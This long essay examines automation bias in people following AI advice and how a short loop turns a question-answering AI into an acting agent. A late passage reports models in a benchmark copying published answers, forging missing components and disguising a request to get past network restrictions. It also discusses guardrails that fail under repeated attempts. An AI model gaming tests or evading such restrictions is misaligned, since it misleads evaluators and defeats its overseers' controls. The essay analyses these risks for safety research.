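Physicians have the training, the professional duty and a reason to judge advice before following it. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group whose recommendations contained errors scored 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after adjustment.

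That group put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, the physicians still got about 62% of those right. They were far from simply carrying out the AI's advice, but even well-trained doctors who were free to consult other sources did worse for having the AI.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues used the stricter method in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI's answers with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. They switched 64.3% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right, and 35.4% of the time when they had been right and the AI was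 wrong.

Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, and in 2 of the 25 cases where they judged that none did.

| Group | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | 0.9 |
| Shaw and Nave, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 1.1 |
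| Shaw and Nave, money and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.6 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, all participants | 72.3% | 61.2% | 1.2 |
| Chanda and colleagues, all physicians | 64.3% | 35.4% | 1.8 |
| Chanda and colleagues, a source seemed to support the AI | 76.9% | 65.2% | 1.2 |
| Chanda and colleagues, no source seemed to | 34.0% | 8.0% | 4.3 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because only Chanda and colleagues excluded cases where the physician already agreed with the AI. Their last two rows are based on small numbers, and physicians who were already drawn to the AI's answer may have judged its sources generously. Trusting a supported answer was also sensible on average, since the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians saw support and 65.8% of the others. But when a citation seems to support a wrong answer, it removes most of the physicians' resistance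 to that answer.

Other medical studies found much less harm. In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted an AI error in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. That figure is low mainly because the AI was wrong only 120 times. The pathologists adopted one in ten of those errors, which is still better than the physicians did in the dermatology study. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, and the AI's advice led them to overturn a correct judgement in about 7% of 560 assessments. Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, but it made the errors more severe.

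*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a classifier couldn't distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but the result would have been the same if they had ignored it.

One plausible reason for the gap is that a pathologist can read the slide independently and weigh the AI's answer against it, whereas a person stuck on a puzzle has only the chatbot's explanation.

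### Advice that people take home

Outside experiments, researchers don't plant errors in the advice, so it is much harder to measure how often people follow wrong advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 people in the UK talk to a chatbot for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and two to three weeks later about 75% of this group said they had followed its advice. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had. Even when the advice was high-stakes, such as a step that would be hard to reverse, more than 60% reported following it.

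These figures only measure h, so they don't show that participants had given up their judgment. Safeguards blocked the few potentially harmful replies (0.09% of the total), and the remaining advice rarely broke professional guidelines. When advice is mostly sensible, someone who judges it well might follow three-quarters of it, but so might someone who carries it out without judging it and sometimes fails to follow through. Participants' wellbeing also ended up no better than that of people who had chatted about their hobbies, so the advice didn't help much.

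*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbot, used AI classifiers to analyse 1.5 million real conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for ones that could lead people to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that go against their values. In some, people repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest, and Claude supplied the exact message, the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending it. Users appeared to send these messages word for word and come back for the next one. Some regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

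Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the conversation could seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.018% of conversations that people had acted in ways they regretted or that went against their values. They think this is probably an undercount, since few people return to a chatbot to report regret. At least moderate potential for any of the three problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. People gave conversations with this potential more thumbs-up ratings than average, which matters if developers train on ratings.

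Sharma and colleagues don't count deference itself as a harm. Patients defer to doctors, and someone short of time can reasonably let a chatbot draft a letter. Harm comes when the letter doesn't express what the sender thinks and the sender doesn't notice. By that standard, a person who copies out a chatbot's message without checking it may still be acting on their own values, but only if the chatbot understood them.

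### Installing the code

In the extreme case, raised in the 2025 discussion of Scientist AI, somebody asks a truthful question-answering AI what code to put in a robot and then installs it. The participant who raised the case thought an oracle would probably be safe if some random process stood between its answers and the world, but here the answer goes directly into the robot.

Here h and f are both 100%, and the person contributes only the question, but that question matters a great deal. Like "Which medicine works best?", "What code will make the robot fetch the ball?" asks for whatever brings about a result the person has chosen. As with the protein search, anything the question leaves open, such as what the robot may knock over on the way, depends on which working program the system happens to find. A careful user would find such problems by reading or testing the code, but someone acting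 as a wire would find them only when the robot started moving.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) is a real version. Two teams of four researchers, none of them robotics experts, programmed robot dogs to retrieve beach balls. One team had Claude and the other had only the internet. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both completed, using programs that Claude had largely written. At one point its dog charged at the other team's table. This happened because the team had told the dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the table was less than five metres away, not because of a fault in the code. The event's organiser grabbed the dog and switched it off.

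The people who passed on the instructions introduced the error, and someone who had not worked on the programming caught it, because a robot heading for a table is easy to recognise as a mistake. Members of both teams also guessed that the team without Claude would do better in a quiz on the software, so the team with Claude, though faster, may have understood less of what it was running.

By June 2026, people had little left to do. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave a newer Claude model most of the same tasks. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot dog, typed the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. On the four tasks that everyone had finished, the model took under 10 minutes, compared with 181 for the earlier team that used Claude. It wrote about 1,000 lines of code in roughly 12 minutes, so reading every line as it appeared would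 have meant reading more than 80 lines a minute. The researcher could still refuse a command, but approval at that speed is weak evidence that the code is good. The model never managed to nudge the ball home gently, a failure people could see without reading the code.

### Hired hands

Some services let AI agents pay people to do things for them. On RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, people list their skills and location, and AI agents find them through a software interface, assign tasks and pay in cryptocurrency. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports the founder's claim of 10,000 users within 48 hours, but says the site is probably a joke. A reporter who offered to work there for two days earned nothing, according to the title of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). RentAHuman now describes paid work collecting data for robotics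 companies and an experiment with a laundromat managed by AI, but the company's account is the only evidence for these, so it is hard to tell how much business there is.

The woman with the headache chose her question and the system replied, whereas a hired worker gets an instruction that somebody else's software chose. The worker can refuse an obviously criminal job. But if the job is to collect a parcel and leave it at an address, they see one step of a plan and cannot judge the rest, so even a conscientious person would follow right and wrong instructions at the same rate. Delivery companies split up work in the same way, and people accept that because someone at the company knows what the parcels are for.

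### What makes an answer hard to refuse

People defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to check independently, according to research reviewed in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The registry entry for the Pakistani trial, reproduced by MedPath, lists other conditions that increase deference, including time constraints, high patient volume and fatigue.

A reviewer with an eight-hour shift has 12 minutes to check each of 40 answers, but only 6 seconds to check each of 4,800. Even a skilled reviewer can't check a drug interaction in 6 seconds.

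People also have less reason to check a reliable system. Suppose that checking an answer takes 10 minutes and acting on a wrong one wastes five hours. Checking saves time only if more than one answer in 30 is wrong. Someone who stops checking once the system is right 99% of the time is being sensible, but is now carrying out its answers without judging them. That's harmless when a mistake wastes five hours. But a long run of good answers teaches people the same habit when one answer in 100,000 could kill somebody, and there it is much more dangerous.

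Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Few people could quickly work out which two numbers multiply to make 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 does. If someone accepts an answer only after that check, h is 100% and f is zero, and they needn't trust the system or understand how it found the numbers. A computer-checked proof works the same way. In September 2026 Anthropic published one for Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude had written in 11 days. Hardly anyone could follow it line by line, but a short, well-tested program can confirm each step. People still have to check that the formal statement matches Fermat's theorem.

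Tested programs are harder to check than proofs but easier to check than advice such as "leave your job". A proof covers every case of what it states, while a test covers only the conditions that someone thought to include. The team with Claude trained its software to recognise its green beach ball, which worked in testing, but on the day the ball was on fake green grass and the robot couldn't find it at first. With "leave your job", there's no test to run beforehand, and the result may take years to appear.

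This favours asking a system for things that people can check, such as proofs, small reversible steps and predictions that can soon be tested. It also limits what we can conclude from the planted-error experiments, because the researchers didn't choose those errors to get past any particular reader. A system that selected answers according to whether people would follow them would make its errors where people don't look, and f would be higher than any of these studies found.

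### Helping people to judge

Displaying advice better doesn't reliably help people judge it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews studies which found that explanations can make people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it is right or wrong. Measures that made people stop and think reduced over-reliance, though people liked them less. Making it more worthwhile to check also reduced over-reliance. Questions that prompted people to reason about an answer helped them spot flawed claims.

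Feedback helps too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the right answer after each round adjusted their reliance to the model's accuracy within a few rounds. But the study notes that such prompt, clear feedback may be the exception in life, where the results of financial or career advice can take a long time to arrive. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, money and feedback together made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. Because the experiment combined the two, it isn't clear which caused the improvement.

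*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of a warning system for doctors. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six cases with optional ChatGPT advice, half of it wrong. Some also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The colour of the light came from the average rating of three other language models. The result is useful, but the system moves part of the judging from the doctor to those models. If they share ChatGPT's blind spots, the light will be green for some of its wrong advice.

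### An actuator or a decision-maker

An engineer might call a person with h/f near 1 an actuator, the part of a machine that turns a signal into movement. On this reading, the quality of what gets done depends only on the answers, and a human in the loop adds only a delay and a formal approval. A question-answering AI with a million such users acts on the world about as directly as an agent that can act in a million places itself, even if the AI has no goals of its own. The experiments support this reading, especially when people are hurried or can't check the answers.

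The other reading is that the person decides, however little thought goes into it. Unlike a motor, they chose to ask, chose this system and can stop at any point. Others can also demand reasons from them when they do harm, and they may change their ways in response. The evidence also gives this reading some support. People consulted the chatbot on only about half of the puzzles, a modest reward and some feedback more than doubled how often they rejected its errors, and no group followed every wrong answer.

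The two readings mostly answer different questions. The first is about whether errors get through and the second is about who is responsible for them, so a doctor can be fully responsible for a prescription and still be useless as a check on it. Confusing the two is dangerous because an organisation can then present a responsible human as a safety measure. If a hospital gives a doctor six seconds for each recommendation, a court will know from the signature whom to question, but the hospital has already decided that nobody will check. Some of the responsibility should fall on whoever set the pace.

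## Turning a question-answerer into a command-follower with a loop

If a hospital gives a doctor six seconds to approve each recommendation, a short program could approve them just as well. Once a program carries out the answers, nobody is left to ignore or refuse them, and the question-answering system now follows commands. Critics of oracles claim that anyone can make this change with almost no effort.

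### One question, asked over and over

Suppose the woman with the headache has chosen medicine A and wants it delivered by six o'clock. A script can get it for her by repeatedly asking a question-answering model what the best next step is, given her goal and what has happened so far.

```
history = empty list
repeat:
    step = ask(goal, history, "What is the best next step?")
    if step is "finished": stop
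    result = carry_out(step)
    add step and result to history
```

On the first pass the history is empty, and the model answers that the best step is to search for nearby pharmacies that stock medicine A. The script runs the search and records that it found two. On the second pass the model answers "Order from the nearer one". The script tries, finds that the pharmacy has closed for the day, and records that. On the third pass the model answers "Order from the other one". The order goes through, the model answers "finished", and the script waits for another command.

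Each answer is only text, and anyone who read one on a screen would call it advice. The model needs no memory, because the script includes the whole history in every question. It also doesn't need to foresee that a pharmacy might be closed, because each result goes into the next question. It only has to give a sensible answer to the current situation.

The script's power depends almost entirely on `carry_out`. If that function can only search a pharmacy's catalogue, that is all the loop can do. If it can run any command on a computer with access to the internet and a bank card, the loop can do whatever a person could do at that keyboard.

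### Picking the highest number

A designer might hope to avoid this by building a system that never suggests anything and only gives probabilities, like the Predictor in the Scientist AI design. But a user can write a list of possible actions, or have another program propose some, and ask how likely each one is to succeed. With invented figures, the answers might be:

| Action | Chance that the medicine arrives by six | Chance of deceiving somebody |
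|---|---|---|
| Order the pharmacy's ordinary delivery | 55% | under 1% |
| Ask a neighbour to collect it | 70% | under 1% |
| Tell the pharmacy that it's an emergency | 90% | nearly 100% |

The script needs one more line to pick the action with the highest chance of success. Here it picks lying to a pharmacist, even though the question-answerer only gave three honest forecasts.

The script and the predictor together are an agent, because they choose an action for its outcome. If the pharmacy stopped giving priority to emergencies, the 90% would fall and the script would ask the neighbour instead. The predictor hasn't changed, just as the chess classifier doesn't change when somebody starts playing its top-graded moves.

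Bengio presents this as a useful feature of the design. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that people can ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and then "just produce a policy out of it". In the example, the script could discard any action with more than a 5% chance of deceiving somebody, and would then ask the neighbour. This filter works for harms that someone thought to include.

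Picking the action with the highest forecast also makes that forecast less reliable. Suppose every candidate action has a 50% chance of success, and the predictor's estimates are typically off by 5 points in either direction. With three candidates, the highest estimate will average about 54%. With 1,000 candidates, it will average about 66%, although the chosen action still succeeds only half the time. The predictor is as accurate as before, but the script picks the action whose chances the predictor overestimated most. Forecasts of harm have the same problem, because the dangerous actions that get past a safety limit are the ones whose danger the predictor has underestimated.

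### A whole program from yes and no

A system that can only answer "yes" or "no" can still write a program, because computers store programs as strings of bits. Suppose somebody wants a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. They ask the system to think of the program it would write if it could, and then ask whether the first bit is a 1. Each later question includes the bits found so far, so every answer continues the same program.

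The program might be `print(float(input())*9/5+32)`, which has 28 characters. At eight bits per character, spelling it out takes 224 yes-or-no questions. Computers store the letter "p" as 01110000, so the first eight answers are no, yes, yes, yes, no, no, no, no. A script can ask all 224 questions and write down the result, which is one of about 10^67 possible strings of that length.

The restriction slows the user down, but the system still has to work out the program to answer correctly. A limit on the number of questions helps more with long programs than with short ones. At 1,000 questions a day, a user could get the temperature converter with less than a quarter of a day's allowance, while a program of a million characters would take about 22 years. A filter could also check the questions, since each one has to state what the program is for, although a user could split a harmful program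 into parts that look harmless.

Limiting an oracle to a short list of permitted answers defends against a system that is trying to get a message out. Here the user does the extracting, even though the system isn't trying to send anything.

Chatbots already produce text by running a predictor in a similar loop. The underlying model gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Ordinary code picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

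### From thought experiment to a hundred lines

Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an oracle could take the place of a genie, because people could ask it how to achieve something instead of ordering it to do so. At the time, no question-answerer was general enough for anyone to try this.

In April 2022 Google researchers released SayCan, which used a language model to plan a robot's work. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* gives the example of cleaning up a spill, which the model broke into steps such as getting a rag and going to the spill. SayCan scored each step the robot knew by multiplying an estimate of how useful the step would be by an estimate of how likely the robot was to manage it, then chose the step with the highest score.

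In October 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google introduced ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between writing out its reasoning and naming an action, such as a Wikipedia search. The result of each action goes into the next prompt. A model trained only to predict text could do this after being shown a few worked examples in its prompt. In March 2023, an open-source program called AutoGPT ran GPT-4 in a loop to pursue any goal a user typed in. It became very popular, though it often repeated itself or strayed from the task.

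Engineers at first made up for the models' weaknesses with more elaborate code. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) reports that SWE-agent, a 2024 scaffold with special commands for finding and editing files, substantially improved models' ability to fix software. Agentless, a rival, was competitive without an open-ended loop. It followed a fixed sequence of finding the fault, repairing it and checking the repair.

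Current models need much less help. *ProgramBench* (2026) describes mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that its developers call a 100-line agent. The model gives one command per turn, and the script runs it directly. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) compared it with two scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode, that add dedicated tools for reading, searching and editing. Three models that anyone can download attempted 642 repairs to real software with each scaffold, and hidden tests graded the results.

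| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for differences, but the pattern was similar on the 51 hardest tasks, where GLM-5.3 solved 43 with the smallest scaffold and 44 with each of the others. Only Inkling, the weakest of the three models, depended much on the scaffold, and it didn't do worst with the smallest one. The scaffold could matter more for how many tokens (pieces of text) a model uses. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent.

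The claim that anyone can easily add a loop is therefore correct for software. But the 100-line figure somewhat understates how much code the system relies on, because the command line gives the model access to everything else on the computer, including decades of other people's programs.

### What training adds

Small errors compound in a loop. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, the chance rises to about 82%. Better error recovery probably explains much of the difference between AutoGPT and today's agents. Dan and colleagues found that running tests after the last edit roughly doubled a model's odds of success. Failed runs were also longer than successful ones, which suggests that the models kept going in the wrong direction.

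METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures progress on long tasks by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks the model completes half the time. METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and reported that models' abilities were still improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a measured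 horizon of 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. According to Newsroom America, it drove the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that, in data OpenAI released, its models' raw ability to predict text barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after the text-prediction stage and the shift to models that reason at length. Text prediction has improved again since then.

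Reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks rewards a model when its actions lead to a result, such as a program that passes its tests. A model trained this way has already learned to get results before anyone writes a loop. Its success with a 100-line scaffold is the usual evidence that conversion is easy, but it doesn't show that 100 lines can turn a model trained only to answer questions into a capable agent. ReAct is better evidence, because its model had learned only to predict text, but its tasks were short, such as looking up facts and playing text-based games.

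Consequence-invariant training would deprive a system of this practice, so a loop around such a system might well be clumsy. This is somewhat reassuring for now, but less so as predictors improve. A system that can accurately forecast the result of every available action doesn't need practice at acting, because the script can pick the action with the best predicted result.

Even trained agents do much worse when their results can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and that its staff judged none of them useful. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also notes that agents' performance drops substantially when METR scores their work as a whole instead of by an automatic test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person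 two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such figures that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do at work, and that the gap is widening. The gap is real, but OpenAI's estimate for the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

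Controlling a body is harder for language models than using a computer. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that in November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints and a camera on its head. Each model wrote and ran code to move the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. After five practice runs per task, the models were tested in rooms they hadn't seen. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. All nine models could steer through a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total.

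The code around the model made a large difference when Astra controlled real robots. The company Robocurve had it use robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. With software that let it adjust speeds and send several movements at once, it succeeded every time and typically took 4 minutes. A minimal scaffold works for software partly because computers, unlike robot arms, carry out commands exactly and return the results at once.

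### Why people add the loop

Yudkowsky observed that most software never asks its user's permission, and a question-answerer in a loop doesn't either. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen explains why people would want to remove the permission step and why systems that act might also become more intelligent.

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, which describes how little a process can gain from speeding up only one part of it. Suppose a system takes a minute to work out each step and a person takes a minute to approve it. Making the system 100 times faster cuts the total only from 120 seconds to 60.6, not quite twice as fast. Removing the person as well cuts it to 0.6 seconds, 200 times faster than the original. The incentive to remove the person therefore grows as the system improves. People may also stop contributing much. In chess contests where humans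 teamed up with programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Branwen, teams increasingly lost because of the human's mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen's second argument is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose researchers want to find, to the nearest milligram, the dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams at which a medicine starts working. Trying doses at random would take on the order of a thousand tests, but ten are enough if each one tests the middle of the remaining range. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by learning to predict moves in human games, and became superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen also gives a short proof that agents need never do worse than tools. An agent can always choose only to report, so one that has learned when to do that can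 match any tool.

The proof is about performance, and a system that can act has more ways to do harm. Much of the agency in Branwen's examples also stays inside the computer, such as choosing which photographs to study or how long to spend on a hard question. A medical question-answerer could choose which old trial to study next without affecting any patient.

Acting matters more when the data don't exist yet. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that nobody can learn what causes what from correlations without making assumptions or intervening. For example, if people with milder headaches tend to choose medicine A, records alone will make it look better than it is. A trial that assigns the medicines at random would correct this, but the system can name the most informative trial and leave doctors to decide whether to run it. That takes longer, so in such cases the argument for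 letting AI act in order to learn is largely about avoiding the delay of waiting for people.

### A rule about pixels

*In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (Steve Byrnes, 2019) accepted that people would have an incentive to build agents but argued that this was a reason to stop at question-answerers. Whatever safe design people choose, someone will be able to get more power by dropping the safeguards, so at some point the world has to agree not to do that. Byrnes thought that a world with good oracles would already have most of the benefits of advanced AI, such as new technology and clearer thinking, and that agreement would be easier to reach at that stage than later. If the oracles weren't capable enough, people could ask them how to build better ones.

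Byrnes proposed a rule that artificial general intelligences "are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen". Outside auditors would have some chance of checking compliance with this rule, whereas it would be very hard to define how restrained an acting system must be. Byrnes also expected that turning an oracle into a dangerous agent would be technically harder than turning a cautious agent into one, because a rogue employee could simply delete the code that makes a cautious agent ask permission.

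The barrier is the weakest part of this case. With a capable general model, the rogue employee needs about a hundred lines of code to turn an oracle into an agent, which isn't much more work than deleting a few lines. Byrnes conceded at the time that the barrier might not be high. One commenter replied that a person who is technically in the loop may make little difference, and that a company upgrading its systems gradually would insist that each version was still narrow enough to be exempt. In 2022 Byrnes added a note that the post contains errors and doesn't reflect his current thinking.

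The pixel rule has held up better, because inspectors can check what a machine is connected to more easily than why it gives a particular answer. But a customer could point a camera at the screen and have a script press keys based on what it shows, so the rule would also have to prevent that.

### Code that nobody has written yet, and code that people can read

Defenders of question-answerers can correctly reply that a system somebody could put in a loop is different from one already in a loop. The model on a hospital's information screen only answers questions, and whoever connects it to the dispensary is responsible for doing so. But whether people will put a model in a loop depends on how well access to it is controlled. If a million people can use a model and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving it a reckless loop, ten of them can be expected to do it. A company that keeps the model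 on its own servers can look for requests that arrive at machine speed with a growing history attached and cut those users off, but it can't do this to people who download the model and run it themselves.

Another reply is that a scaffold is ordinary code, so people can read it. How much they learn depends on the kind of loop. The script that picks the highest probability contains the goal, the candidate actions and the safety limits. A reader could see that nothing rules out lying to the pharmacist and add a line to forbid it. mini-SWE-agent's code amounts to "run whatever the model answers", so a reader learns only that almost anything might happen.

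The SWE-Bench Pro tests illustrate the second problem. Models behaved in ways that nobody could have predicted by reading the scaffold. One leading model copied published solutions from the internet on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those solutions held up once the testers blocked the site it had copied from. When some models couldn't download a software component they needed, they forged one. In one run, a Gemini model disguised a request for a component as permitted traffic.

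However, the testers stopped most of it by changing the code around the models. They cut off all network access except the connection to the model, and they graded each repair in a clean copy of the software, where forgeries made outside the repair no longer worked. People can limit what a loop is able to do by changing its code, even when they can't tell from reading the code what the loop will try.

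Scientist AI aims for the more readable kind, but its guarantees don't cover agents built on the Predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* leaves it to future work to show that such agents are safe.

The guarantees don't carry over automatically, because the guardrail's cautious option is to withhold an answer. The paper notes that an agent would need a safe default action instead, which can be hard to find. A robot carrying a pan of boiling water can't safely let go, and a script that stops after paying but before giving a delivery address has wasted the money.

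Retrying also makes the guardrail less reliable. Suppose it wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, independently each time. It will almost certainly catch any single harmful plan, but a script that keeps proposing them has about a 63% chance of getting one through within 10,000 attempts. A loop that responds to each refusal by looking for a way around it would do this even if nobody intended it.

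Bengio told Wiblin that the next step in the research is to build an agent with the same kind of guarantees, and that much of the same mathematics should apply. He also acknowledged that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail.
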